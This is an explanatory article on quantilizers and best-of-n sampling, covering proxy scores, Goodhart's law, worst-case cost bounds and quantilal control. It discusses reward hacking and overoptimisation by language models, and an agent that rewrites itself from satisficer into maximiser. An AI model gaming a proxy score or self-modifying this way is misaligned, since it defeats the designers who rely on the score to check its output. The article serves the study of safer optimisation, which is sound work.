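# How hard to select on an imperfect score: quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

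## Selecting from a base policy with an imperfect score

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling are two rules for getting better actions or answers out of a system that already produces passable ones. Both take candidates from that system, rank them by a numerical score and favour those near the top. The quantilizer comes from theoretical work on safe artificial agents, and best-of-n comes from engineering work on language models. In both cases, the score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, so a candidate can score well for the wrong reasons. Favouring high scores a little tends to help, but favouring them a lot can do harm, and much of the research on the two rules concerns how strongly one can select before the harm begins.

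A program that summarizes articles can pick its words partly at random and so produce many different drafts of the same summary. When there are too many to read, an automatic grader can score each draft, and the program's owner publishes the one with the best score. ROUGE, a long-established grader, counts the words and phrases that a draft shares with a summary written by a person, but a draft can share many of them and still get the facts wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and presents a different grader. The researchers paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, then trained a neural network, called a reward model, to give every summary a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. The reward model is a better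 grader than ROUGE, but the human judgements behind it are noisy. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

The summary program is the *base policy*, the distribution from which candidates come. For an artificial agent, the base policy might instead be the actions a person could take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. The mark is the *proxy score*. It only approximates a summary's *true value*, which is how well the summary meets the owner's wants. *Selectivity* is how strongly a rule favours candidates with high proxy scores.

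### The two rules

A q-quantilizer, where q is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, draws at random from the top fraction q of the base policy:

1. Rank all possible candidates by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the candidates' probabilities under the base policy, until the sum reaches q. If the last candidates tie, or the last one overshoots, count only the part that fits.
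3. Draw one candidate from those counted, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

The fraction is a share of probability, so a thousand bizarre actions that people almost never take make up very little of the top 1%, however high they score. Nobody can rank every possible summary, but one can approximate the rule by drawing a large batch of drafts, keeping the best-scoring fraction q and picking one of those at random.

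Best-of-n needs no such approximation:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base policy.
2. Score each of them.
3. Return the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

With q = 1 or n = 1, both rules match the base policy. Both can select only from the candidates to which the base policy gives some probability (its support), so as q shrinks towards 0 or n grows very large, they approach maximising the proxy score within that support.

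Here is an invented example of what can happen in between. Suppose that 90% of the program's drafts are ordinary, and a careful reader and the grader both give them 5 out of 10. Another 9% are good, and both give them 8. The remaining 1% are a meaningless string of phrases that the reader would give 0 but that happens to get a 10 from the grader.

| Rule and setting | Average proxy score | Average true value |
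|---|---|---|
| Base policy (q = 1 or n = 1) | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/10 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/50 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/100 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The proxy score climbs all the way, while the true value climbs and then collapses. (The quantilizer looks better here at its peak, but only because a cut at 1/10 falls exactly where the ordinary drafts begin. Nothing general follows about which rule is better.)

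*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true value can change as selection gets harder. Rising and then falling is one, and small changes to the summary program produce the other three. The true value would never fall if there were no nonsense drafts, and it would fall from the first step if there were no good ones. If the 1 in 100 were brilliant and the 9 in 100 were nonsense with slightly lower marks, moderate selection would hurt and extreme selection would help. When the true value rises and then falls, the paper uses the term "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which further selection distorts the output without any gain in true value.

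### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind the collapse is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the law's popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the older, narrower wording, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a factory's paperclip output may track its usefulness to its owner well among existing factories, but stop tracking it for a factory that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences.

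In machine learning, the same problem is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when developers optimise a language model against a fixed reward model, the learned score almost always rises, while quality as people judge it improves at first and then often declines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistician's point of view, lists repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers among the symptoms.

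In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, if every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and therefore useless. Leaving terms out of the proxy to make it narrower does not usually make it unhackable either. These results show what can go wrong, but not whether a particular rule, drawing from a particular base policy, will ever reach a policy where the proxy misleads. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result also suggests that the particular case matters, since they prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the proxy's error, that is, on how often very large errors occur.

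A designer who can't perfect the score can still choose how strongly to optimize it. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, explained why this choice matters in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). Suppose that the proxy does not overestimate the true value by much *on average across the base policy*, which is roughly what a designer learns by checking the score against typical candidates. The designer still knows very little about any single rare candidate, because an enormous overestimate on something the base policy hardly ever produces barely changes the average. In the summary example, the grader's average error across the program's drafts is only a tenth of a point, but all of that error is in the drafts with the highest marks.

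The trade-off is between raising the score and staying close to the outputs on which somebody checked it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a reward model that predicts well on its training distribution need not behave well on the different distribution that optimisation produces. When Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser, they subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the summariser moved away from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data.

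Comparing selection rules requires measures of how far each rule departs from the base policy and how much it improves on it. The *density ratio* of a candidate is how many times more likely it is under the selection rule than under the base policy, so a quantilizer with q = 1/10 gives each nonsense summary a density ratio of 10. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the candidates the rule returns. It is measured in nats and is zero when the rule copies the base policy. The *win rate* is the probability that a selected candidate beats a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half.

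### Satisficing and the quantilizer

The older of the two lines of thought goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955). As Michael Byron recounts in his introduction to a collection of essays on satisficing, Simon argued that the classic rules of rational choice require powers of calculation that no human has. Simon proposed satisficing instead, which means setting a level that is good enough and accepting an option that reaches it.

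Taylor put the idea to a different use when she introduced the quantilizer in 2015, as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Simon's decision-makers settle for less because they cannot compute the best option, whereas Taylor was concerned about an agent that can compute it, but from a utility function that leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing her article, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A maximiser may well choose this, but a quantilizer whose base policy consists of human-like actions is much less likely to, since people hardly ever act that way. According to the post, an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of their benefits along with the risks.

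Satisficing already had a known weakness as a safety measure, which Stuart Armstrong described in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. An agent that always takes the best option achieves at least as much expected utility as an otherwise equal agent that sometimes settles for less, so becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach that level. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9, which it can refuse to get 10 instead. The agent can foresee that it would accept the 9, so its expectation is 8.5, which is below target. As a maximiser, it would hold out for the 10, which would raise its expectation to exactly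 9.

Other commenters replied that the result depends on the definition. If the utility function itself is capped, so that paperclips beyond 9 are worth nothing, the agent gains nothing by becoming an unlimited maximiser. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser of a bounded function. By the end, they more or less agreed on the facts but still disagreed about the word "satisficer". The underlying problem is that satisficing doesn't determine which of the many good-enough actions the agent takes, and building a maximiser may be one of them.

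A quantilizer fills that gap with a random draw weighted by the base policy, and Taylor's reply, as MIRI reports it, relies on this. Maximising is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, even though it can be an excellent way to satisfice. If the base policy would very rarely hand the decision over to a maximiser, a quantilizer is also unlikely to do so, even when it would score very well. A q-quantilizer can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so with q = 0.01, something that people do once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. The reply therefore depends on how rare the action is under the base policy. Engineers build optimisers for a living, so a base policy modelled on their working day would offer less protection.

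The *Quantilization* reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Reranking and best-of-n

Best-of-n has a more practical origin. Engineers with a language model and a way to score its outputs could sample several and keep the one with the highest score, a method also called reranking or, loosely, rejection sampling. Learned reward models made the scores good enough to make this worthwhile on open-ended tasks, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits the rule in its current form to Stiennon and colleagues. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, used it with 4, 16 or 64 answers. The base policy was by default a model trained to imitate human demonstrators. The method was attractive because it needs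 no further training, only more computation for each question.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that the best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites, and that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preferences. Raising n improved quality but took more computing time. Once people raised n far enough, they faced the safety question that had motivated the quantilizer from the start, which was how far to trust the score.

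### What proofs and experiments can settle

A proof about selectivity holds in every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of, but only in those cases. Taylor's argument assumes that the score is accurate on average across the base policy, which a designer has to establish by other means. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem likewise takes the distribution of errors as given, and ordinary testing reveals least about the tail of that distribution.

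An experiment has no such requirements, but it covers only the models, tasks and settings that were tried, and it often needs a substitute for the true value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. Their results therefore apply to human judges only to the extent that the model and the judges make similar errors. Experiments are also limited by the number of drafts they sample. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 drafts barely shifts the averages in an experiment that stops at best-of-64, but if the grader ranks it first, it is almost certain to be selected at best-of-100,000.

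## Worst-case proofs: what a quantilizer guarantees

Taylor's proofs assume very little about which actions the proxy score overrates. MIRI gives the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its designer can estimate each action's profit, but has no formula for the harm and doesn't know which actions would cause it.

In the proofs, every possible action a has three numbers attached to it:

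- P(a) is its probability under the base policy.
- U(a) is its proxy score, which the designer can calculate.
- c(a) is its hidden cost, which the designer can't calculate and which is never negative.

The true value of an action a is U(a) − c(a), its score minus a hidden cost. The designer knows that this cost averages at most k when actions come from the base policy. If the base policy is a human trader, k limits the average harm from human trading, but a rare action can still have a huge cost. In the worst case, an opponent learns the designer's selection rule and then assigns costs to do the most damage while keeping the base policy's average at or below k.

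### The cost bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that a q-quantilizer chooses action a. Three steps show that its expected cost is at most k/q:

1. A fully counted action gets probability P(a)/q, an action counted only in part gets less, and all the others get zero. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Since no cost is negative, the inequality keeps its direction: Q(a)c(a) ≤ P(a)c(a)/q.
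3. Add this up over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side becomes the base policy's expected cost divided by q, which is at most k/q.

Definitions of the quantilizer differ slightly in how they handle ties at the cut-off. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Step 1 holds under both definitions.

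The average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base policy, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. These multiples hold whatever the value of k. The average cost can also reach these limits. In the earlier summary example, k is 0.1 and the gap between proxy score and true value is 0.1/q in every quantilizer row of the table, because the errors are where the imaginary opponent would have put them.

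### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer. The guarantee is that the rule's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever the costs turn out to be.

The proof begins by showing that such a rule can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. Suppose that a rule R did so for some action x. The opponent could then set c(x) = k/P(x) and the cost of every other action to zero. The base policy's expected cost would be exactly k, the maximum allowed. The expected cost of R would be R(x) × k/P(x), which is k times the density ratio of x and therefore more than k/q. If the base policy never takes x, the opponent can make c(x) as large as they like without changing the base policy's expected cost, so a protected rule must never take x either.

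It remains to find the highest expected score under that cap. Think of each action as a glass that holds P(a)/q, with one litre of probability to pour. The way to get the highest average score is to fill the highest-scoring glasses first and stop when the litre runs out, and that is what a quantilizer does. In symbols, let M be the score of the last action counted. Since Q and R both add up to 1, the quantilizer's advantage in expected score over any other rule R is

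Σ (Q(a) − R(a)) × (U(a) − M).

No term in this sum is negative. For actions that score above M, the quantilizer assigns as much probability as the cap allows, so both brackets are zero or positive. For actions that score below M, it assigns no probability, so the first bracket is zero or negative and the second is negative. For actions that score exactly M, the second bracket is zero.

Putting the two halves together gives a statement about true value. Whatever rule a designer starts with, let t be its largest density ratio. The opponent can make it cost k × t. The quantilizer with q = 1/t costs no more than that at worst, and it scores at least as well. So the rule with the best worst case is always a quantilizer for some q, and what it maximises is a lower bound:

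expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

In Taylor's version the agent can also do nothing, which is worth zero, and it acts only if the best available bound is above zero.

The proxy may also underestimate some actions. The same bound holds if the designer knows that the absolute error averages at most k under the base policy, because the opponent gains nothing by making an action better than its score.

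A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, considers this optimality theorem the important part of the work, more so than the general advice to stay near a safe policy, which ordinary training of language models already follows. On this reading, the quantilizer is for someone who can point to a safe base policy but can say almost nothing about the costs except that they are never negative. The commenter adds that best-of-n is optimal too, by a different criterion. (Researchers studying regret later arrived at the same top-quantile rule by another route.)

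### Rules that settle on one action

A more obvious way to combine a high score with ordinary behaviour is to give each action a bonus for being likely. The designer picks a weight λ, and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) + λ log P(a). Outlandish actions have very low probabilities, so they receive a heavy penalty.

This rule is much less safe than it looks because it puts all of its probability on a single action. That action's density ratio is 1/P(a), which can be very large even for ordinary behaviour. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly among a million actions. They all get the same bonus, so λ makes no difference and the agent takes the top scorer. With k = 0.005, that action's cost could be as high as 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. A 0.1-quantilizer spreads its choice over 100,000 actions, so its expected cost can't exceed 0.05. As the number of actions grows towards a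 continuum, the probability of each one shrinks to zero and the single-action rule's worst-case cost grows without limit.

Carey uses this argument against methods that maximize a weighted sum of a reward for scoring well and a reward for imitating demonstrations. He says that, to his knowledge, every published algorithm combining the two was a variation on this sum, and that their losses can be arbitrarily severe when the reward is wrong. But the objection depends on the agent ending up with one action. A penalty on KL divergence applies to the whole distribution of choices, and the optimal distribution under it stays random. If the scores are bounded, its density ratios are too, so it has a worst-case guarantee, although a quantilizer with the same largest density ratio would have one at least as good.

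### Choosing q from k

With the lower bound in hand, a designer who knows k can calculate the best q. Suppose that scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has scores from 1 − q to 1, with an average of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Its slope with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(2k). The guarantee there is 1 − √(2k). Here are the figures for k = 0.005, which means that the proxy overestimates a typical action by half a hundredth of the scale:

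| q | Expected proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.250 | 0.740 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.005 | 0.998 | 1.000 | −0.003 |

In the worst case, selecting at q = 0.01, ten times harder than the optimal q = 0.1, is exactly as bad as not selecting at all. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises the score by 0.45 and leaves only 0.05 to gain, while each halving of q doubles the possible harm.

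Best-of-10 also makes no action more than ten times as likely as the base policy does. With these evenly spread scores, its expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91, so its guarantee is about 0.86. As the theorem requires, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is higher, but only slightly, at 0.90.

For other distributions of scores, the guarantee is the sum of the scores in the top slice, weighted by their base probabilities, minus k, all divided by q. Admitting slightly lower-scoring actions raises the guarantee while their scores are above it and lowers it once they are below. The best cut-off is therefore the point where the next action's score has fallen to the guarantee. In the table, the 0.1-quantilizer's lowest admitted score and its guarantee are both 0.9. In the summary example, the guarantee at q = 1/10 is 7.2, which lies between the good drafts at 8 and the ordinary ones at 5, so 1/10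 is the best setting. Because the scores in that example take only a few distinct values, the choice hardly depends on k. Any k between 0.02 and 0.32 leads to q = 1/10, and any larger k makes plain imitation best.

Pure maximisation (q shrinking to zero) can't have the best guarantee when the scores are bounded and k is above zero, because the cost term grows without limit.

All of this requires a value for k. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post, objects to choosing q by deciding how much cost to tolerate, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost would be too much. It proposes setting q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the proxy's average error on new cases from the same distribution. The simplest way to get one is to test the proxy on cases kept out of its training, then add a margin for sampling error.

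A rough calculation shows how much testing this would take. Suppose no error can exceed 1 on the scoring scale, and a designer checks 600 randomly drawn actions and finds no errors. The designer can then be about 95% confident that the average error is below 0.005. With evenly spread scores, that justifies q = 0.1. Selecting ten times as hard, at q = 0.01, requires a bound of k = 0.00005 on the average error, and so about 60,000 checks with no errors found, a hundred times as many.

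If there is no limit on how large an error can be, no number of checks is enough, because one disastrous action missing from the sample could make the average error any size. The stock-market crash example has this problem. A designer can count the worst outcome as 1 and rescale everything else, but ordinary profits then become tiny fractions, and k has to be even smaller before selection has any guaranteed benefit.

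Theory can also provide limits without held-out data, but they tend to be loose. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* mentions a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated true error is 1.8%. If k were too high by the same factor of nine, the formula √(2k) would give a q three times too large, which is at least an error on the safe side.

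Other papers treat the choice of threshold as an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may be wrong, takes the quantilizing threshold as given and asks when an agent could adapt it from experience. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or find a trustworthy base distribution. It calls quantilization risky because selecting harder seems to improve performance, while adding risk, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly. The table shows how that could happen. The proxy score rises all the way down the second column, so a designer watching only that score would not see that the last column has reversed direction.

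### When the hidden part can also be good

Taylor's setting allows only hidden costs. Carey generalises it to what he calls a robust reward problem, in which the true value of an action is its known score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and the hidden reward must average at least −k under that policy. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then show them in the demonstrations.

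This condition is weaker than a bound on the average size of the error, because hidden gains and losses can cancel. A proxy that overestimates by 0.005 on average may be very wrong about most actions, in both directions, whereas a proxy with an average error size of 0.005 is accurate nearly everywhere. The guarantee a designer can give therefore depends on how good or bad the hidden part of any single action could be.

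**No action is much better than its score.** Suppose that the hidden reward never exceeds some ceiling b. Quantilizing is still the best strategy, and its guarantee is

expected score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The proof applies Taylor's argument with b minus the hidden reward as the cost, which works because this difference is never negative. Its average under the base policy is at most b + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q, and rearranging gives the formula. When b = 0, the formula reduces to Taylor's bound.

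Allowing even small hidden gains can greatly weaken the guarantee. In the example with evenly spread scores and k = 0.005, allowing gains of up to b = 0.1 cuts the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.90 to zero. The opponent can now give nearly every action a small hidden bonus, which offsets a much larger loss among the top scorers in the average. The best setting moves to about q = 0.46, where the guarantee is about 0.64, still above the 0.495 for imitation.

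Some tasks fit the assumption that b = 0. Suppose a designer scores a pinball player by its points but dislikes one trick for trapping the ball. The hidden reward is then a penalty for the trick, so it is never above zero. Carey later tested quantilizers on this game. The assumption is harder to defend when ordinary human behaviour has benefits that nobody thought to score, because a quantilizer might drop the actions that provide them.

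**No action is much worse than its score.** Suppose the hidden reward never falls below −b but has no upper limit. Then always taking the top-scoring action yields at least the maximum score minus b, and imitating the base policy yields at least the average score minus k.

Quantilizing with any q below 1 guarantees less than maximising here. A quantilizer never takes the lowest-scoring actions, so the opponent can satisfy the condition on the average by giving those actions huge rewards, then impose the full loss b on every action the quantilizer might take. Maximising can also lose b, but it starts from the highest score. With evenly spread scores and k = 0.005, maximising guarantees 1 − b and a 0.1-quantilizer only 0.95 − b. Imitation guarantees 0.495, so it is better than both once b is above 0.505.

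Carey states his theorem for this case slightly too strongly. He says the opponent can hold any strategy down to both guarantees at once, but his proof shows only that the opponent can hold it to a weighted average of the two, which can be above the smaller one. It follows that no strategy guarantees more than the *larger*, which is enough for his practical conclusion that a designer should either maximise or imitate.

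If neither limit holds, the hidden reward can be arbitrarily high or low, and imitating the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the base policy and some other action less often. The opponent can assign a huge loss to the first action and a huge gain to the second, balanced so that the base policy's average stays the same. This can make the strategy's expected value arbitrarily low.

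The task determines which case applies, however carefully the quantilizer is run. The last case is the natural one for an agent with wide powers, whose actions might do great unseen good or great unseen harm, and in that case the worst-case argument is against any selection at all. A designer can restore Taylor's bound in all three cases by measuring the average size of the error as well as its average direction. But this requires finding out the true value of individual actions, whereas Carey's condition requires only that people's behaviour be acceptable on the whole.

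### Cutting off the top as well

A quantilizer can still pick the highest-scoring action, the one a maximiser would have taken. A forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, proposes drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or always taking the 99th-percentile action.

Excluding the top 1% makes the guarantee worse under Taylor's assumptions. Drawing from the remaining slice, which holds 9% of the base policy, multiplies probabilities by 1/0.09, or about 11, compared with 10 for the full top 10%. The opponent can see the cut and will put the cost just below it. In the running example, the expected score drops from 0.95 to 0.945, the possible cost rises from 0.05 to about 0.056, and the guarantee falls from 0.90 to about 0.89. Always taking the 99th-percentile action is far worse because, like the likelihood bonus, it puts all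 the probability on one action.

The loss from cutting is small, however, and a little knowledge of where the errors are is enough to reverse it. If the designer knows that at least a fifth of the total error is in the top 1% of scores, the opponent has at most 0.004 of the budget left for the slice between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The guarantee there is then just over 0.90, level with the quantilizer's. If more of the error is at the top, cutting gives the better guarantee. In the summary example, all of the error is in the top 1%, so a rule that skipped that 1% and drew from the next 9% would return only good drafts, with a true value of 8, compared with 7.2 for the best quantilizer.

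*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* gets a similar result from a different kind of error bound. The designer has a probability distribution over each action's true value instead of a single score, and knows a limit on the average *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability density that these distributions give to the true values. (Log loss can be negative, so the post adds a constant to it before applying the cost bound, which works only for quantities that are never negative.) When the estimates near the top are too noisy, the strategy with the best guarantee leaves those actions out. This strategy can still be seen as a kind of quantilizer that ranks actions by a pessimistic estimate of their value, so an action with a high average and a very wide spread ranks low. When the designer knows only the average distance between proxy and truth, as in Taylor's argument,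 the best strategy is always an ordinary quantilizer.

A stronger assumption is that the designer knows the probability distribution of the errors. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, works through examples. In one, true values follow a standard normal distribution and the errors are also normal, but the spread of the error varies at random from action to action and is occasionally very large. Actions with moderate scores, quite close to zero, then have the highest expected true value. At very high scores, the expected true value falls back towards the overall average, because such scores nearly always come from very large errors. The best policy is to calculate which score has the highest expected true value and always take an action with that score, with no random draw.

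How well that policy works depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is. The report finds that mistaken beliefs about the errors can bring Goodhart's law back, and according to an answer to the forum question, the ideal percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about how errors and true values are distributed. A quantilizer works without this knowledge, which designers often lack, but gives up some performance in exchange.

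According to another answer to the question, a quantilizer is acceptable for modest tasks such as stacking blocks, provided that the disasters are edge cases around the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough. It is less promising for curing cancer, because a working plan would be far outside what people normally do, and a quantilizer restricts the agent to likely actions. Chaining a hundred 99th-percentile actions could lead somewhere new, but the simple guarantee for each action doesn't carry over to the whole chain.

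## Where the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

The cost bound of k/q covers a single draw from the base policy. An agent that trades shares all day, or writes a long text one sentence at a time, makes many draws, and each can multiply the odds of a rare outcome. The bound also takes the base policy as given, so it offers little reassurance if that policy is itself unsafe.

### Repeated decisions

Taylor illustrates the first problem with a simple two-round game. In each round, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives it as their score. The base policy picks uniformly from that range. A designer can apply q = 1/8 (the top 12.5%) to each round separately or to the pair of numbers as a whole. The first two rows of the table compare these choices, and the other two use values of q that make the density ratios match.

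| What the quantilizer ranks | Pairs it can return | Largest density ratio | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number, q = 1/8 | Both at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.875 |
| The pair, q = 1/8 | Total at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.667 |
| Each number, q = 0.354 | Both at least 0.646 | 8 | 1.646 |
| The pair, q = 1/64 | Total at least 1.823 | 64 | 1.882 |

Separate selection scores better at q = 1/8 only because it selects eight times harder. If all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875, the expected cost is 64 times the base policy's under separate selection and 8 times under pair selection. At equal density ratios, pair selection scores slightly higher, as the optimality theorem implies.

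Over T separate choices, the largest density ratio for the whole sequence is (1/q)^T, so even q = 0.99 allows a ratio of about 23,000 after a thousand choices. To keep the total ratio at 10 over 100 choices, a designer has to set q = 0.977, which discards only the worst 2.3% of options at each choice. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that raises the average total from 50 to about 51.1. Drawing from the top tenth of whole sequences, ranked by total score, has the same ratio of 10 but raises the average total to about 55.1, more than four times the gain.

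The same arithmetic applies to a language model that writes a 20-sentence summary. Its owner can generate four complete drafts and keep the best, or generate four candidates for each sentence in turn and keep the best of each. Both methods generate 80 sentences. Choosing among complete drafts makes any summary at most 4 times as likely as it is under the base policy, but choosing sentence by sentence can make a summary up to 4^20 times as likely, which is about a trillion. Step-by-step selection can therefore select extremely hard with little compute, and someone who looks only at the setting for each step could easily miss this.

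### When costs add up

Whether the large ratio does any harm depends on where the errors are. Suppose the rounds are independent and the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its choices. Quantilizing each choice makes its expected cost at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy, so the expected total is also at most 1/q times the base policy's, however many choices there are. With a hundred choices at q = 0.1, the expected total is at most 10 times the base policy's, even though some sequences have become 10^100 times as likely.

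This assumption of additive costs is reasonable for some errors. For example, a wrong date in one sentence of a summary does about the same damage whatever the other sentences contain. The assumption fails when every sentence in a summary is accurate but the selection of facts is misleading.

In Taylor's counterexample, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy decides by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. A trader that bought and sold in the right order would write out the code of a hostile AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, so on the additive assumption this trader does at most twice as much harm as the base policy. Yet the coin would produce that file with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000. Taylor's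 point was that a designer who assumes harm is additive has no protection against such a policy. She did not think that quantilizing each trade separately would produce one, and suspected that the method is usually safe, but she left open what weaker assumption would justify it.

Even when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, the guarantee can fail if one choice affects the next. For example, suppose a driver turns onto a mountain road on 10% of trips and from there takes an icy pass 10% of the time, so that 1% of all trips cross the pass. If both turns rank first, a 0.1-quantilizer at each junction crosses the pass on every trip, 100 times as often as the driver. The limit of 10 no longer holds, even though all the danger is on the pass, because the first choice determines where the agent makes the second.

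### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for problems like the driver's. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states with probabilities determined by its current state and action. Every state has a known reward and a hidden penalty that is never negative. The agent maximises the average reward over time, with later steps counting for less. Under the base policy, the average penalty is at most k.

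The worst-case argument is the same as for a single decision, except that it now applies to visits. For each state, take the share of time that the agent spends there, again with later steps counting for less, and divide it by the base policy's share. An opponent who knows the agent's policy will put the whole penalty on the state where this ratio is largest. The guaranteed value is therefore

expected proxy score − k × (largest ratio of visits to any one state).

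Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this quantity "quantilal". Suppose that crossing the icy pass adds one point to the driver's total score and nothing else affects the score. Crossing with probability p guarantees p − 100kp for any p above 1%, so the quantilal policy always crosses if k is below 0.01 and copies the base policy if k is above it. The ratio at each junction never exceeds 10, but the penalty reflects the full hundredfold increase in the probability of crossing.

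An agent can't freely choose its share of time in each state, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. A quantilal policy therefore generally isn't a draw from the top slice of anything. It can still be simple if later steps are discounted at a constant rate, since the agent then needs only a fixed set of action probabilities for each state and no memory of how it got there. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to randomise, and it depends on the agent's starting state, which affects how often the base policy visits each state.

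Kosoy first proved that a computer can approximate a quantilal policy as closely as required in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then gave a method that finds one exactly. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples:

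1. The unknowns are the share of time spent in each state taking each action, and the guaranteed value.
2. The shares must add up to 1, obey the rules for moving between states, and be zero in any state that the base policy never visits.
3. For every other state, the guaranteed value can't exceed the expected score minus k times that state's visit ratio.
4. The program finds the largest guaranteed value that meets these conditions. Dividing each action's share by its state's total share gives the action probabilities.

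Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in this setting. But the designer has to know the transition probabilities, and the problem's size grows with the number of states. Each state must record everything that the hidden cost depends on. In the trading example that means the whole file so far, which gives more than 2^1,000,000 states, so an algorithm polynomial in the number of states is useless. Because of the assumption about costs, the method is practical only where a short description of the present is enough to determine the hidden cost.

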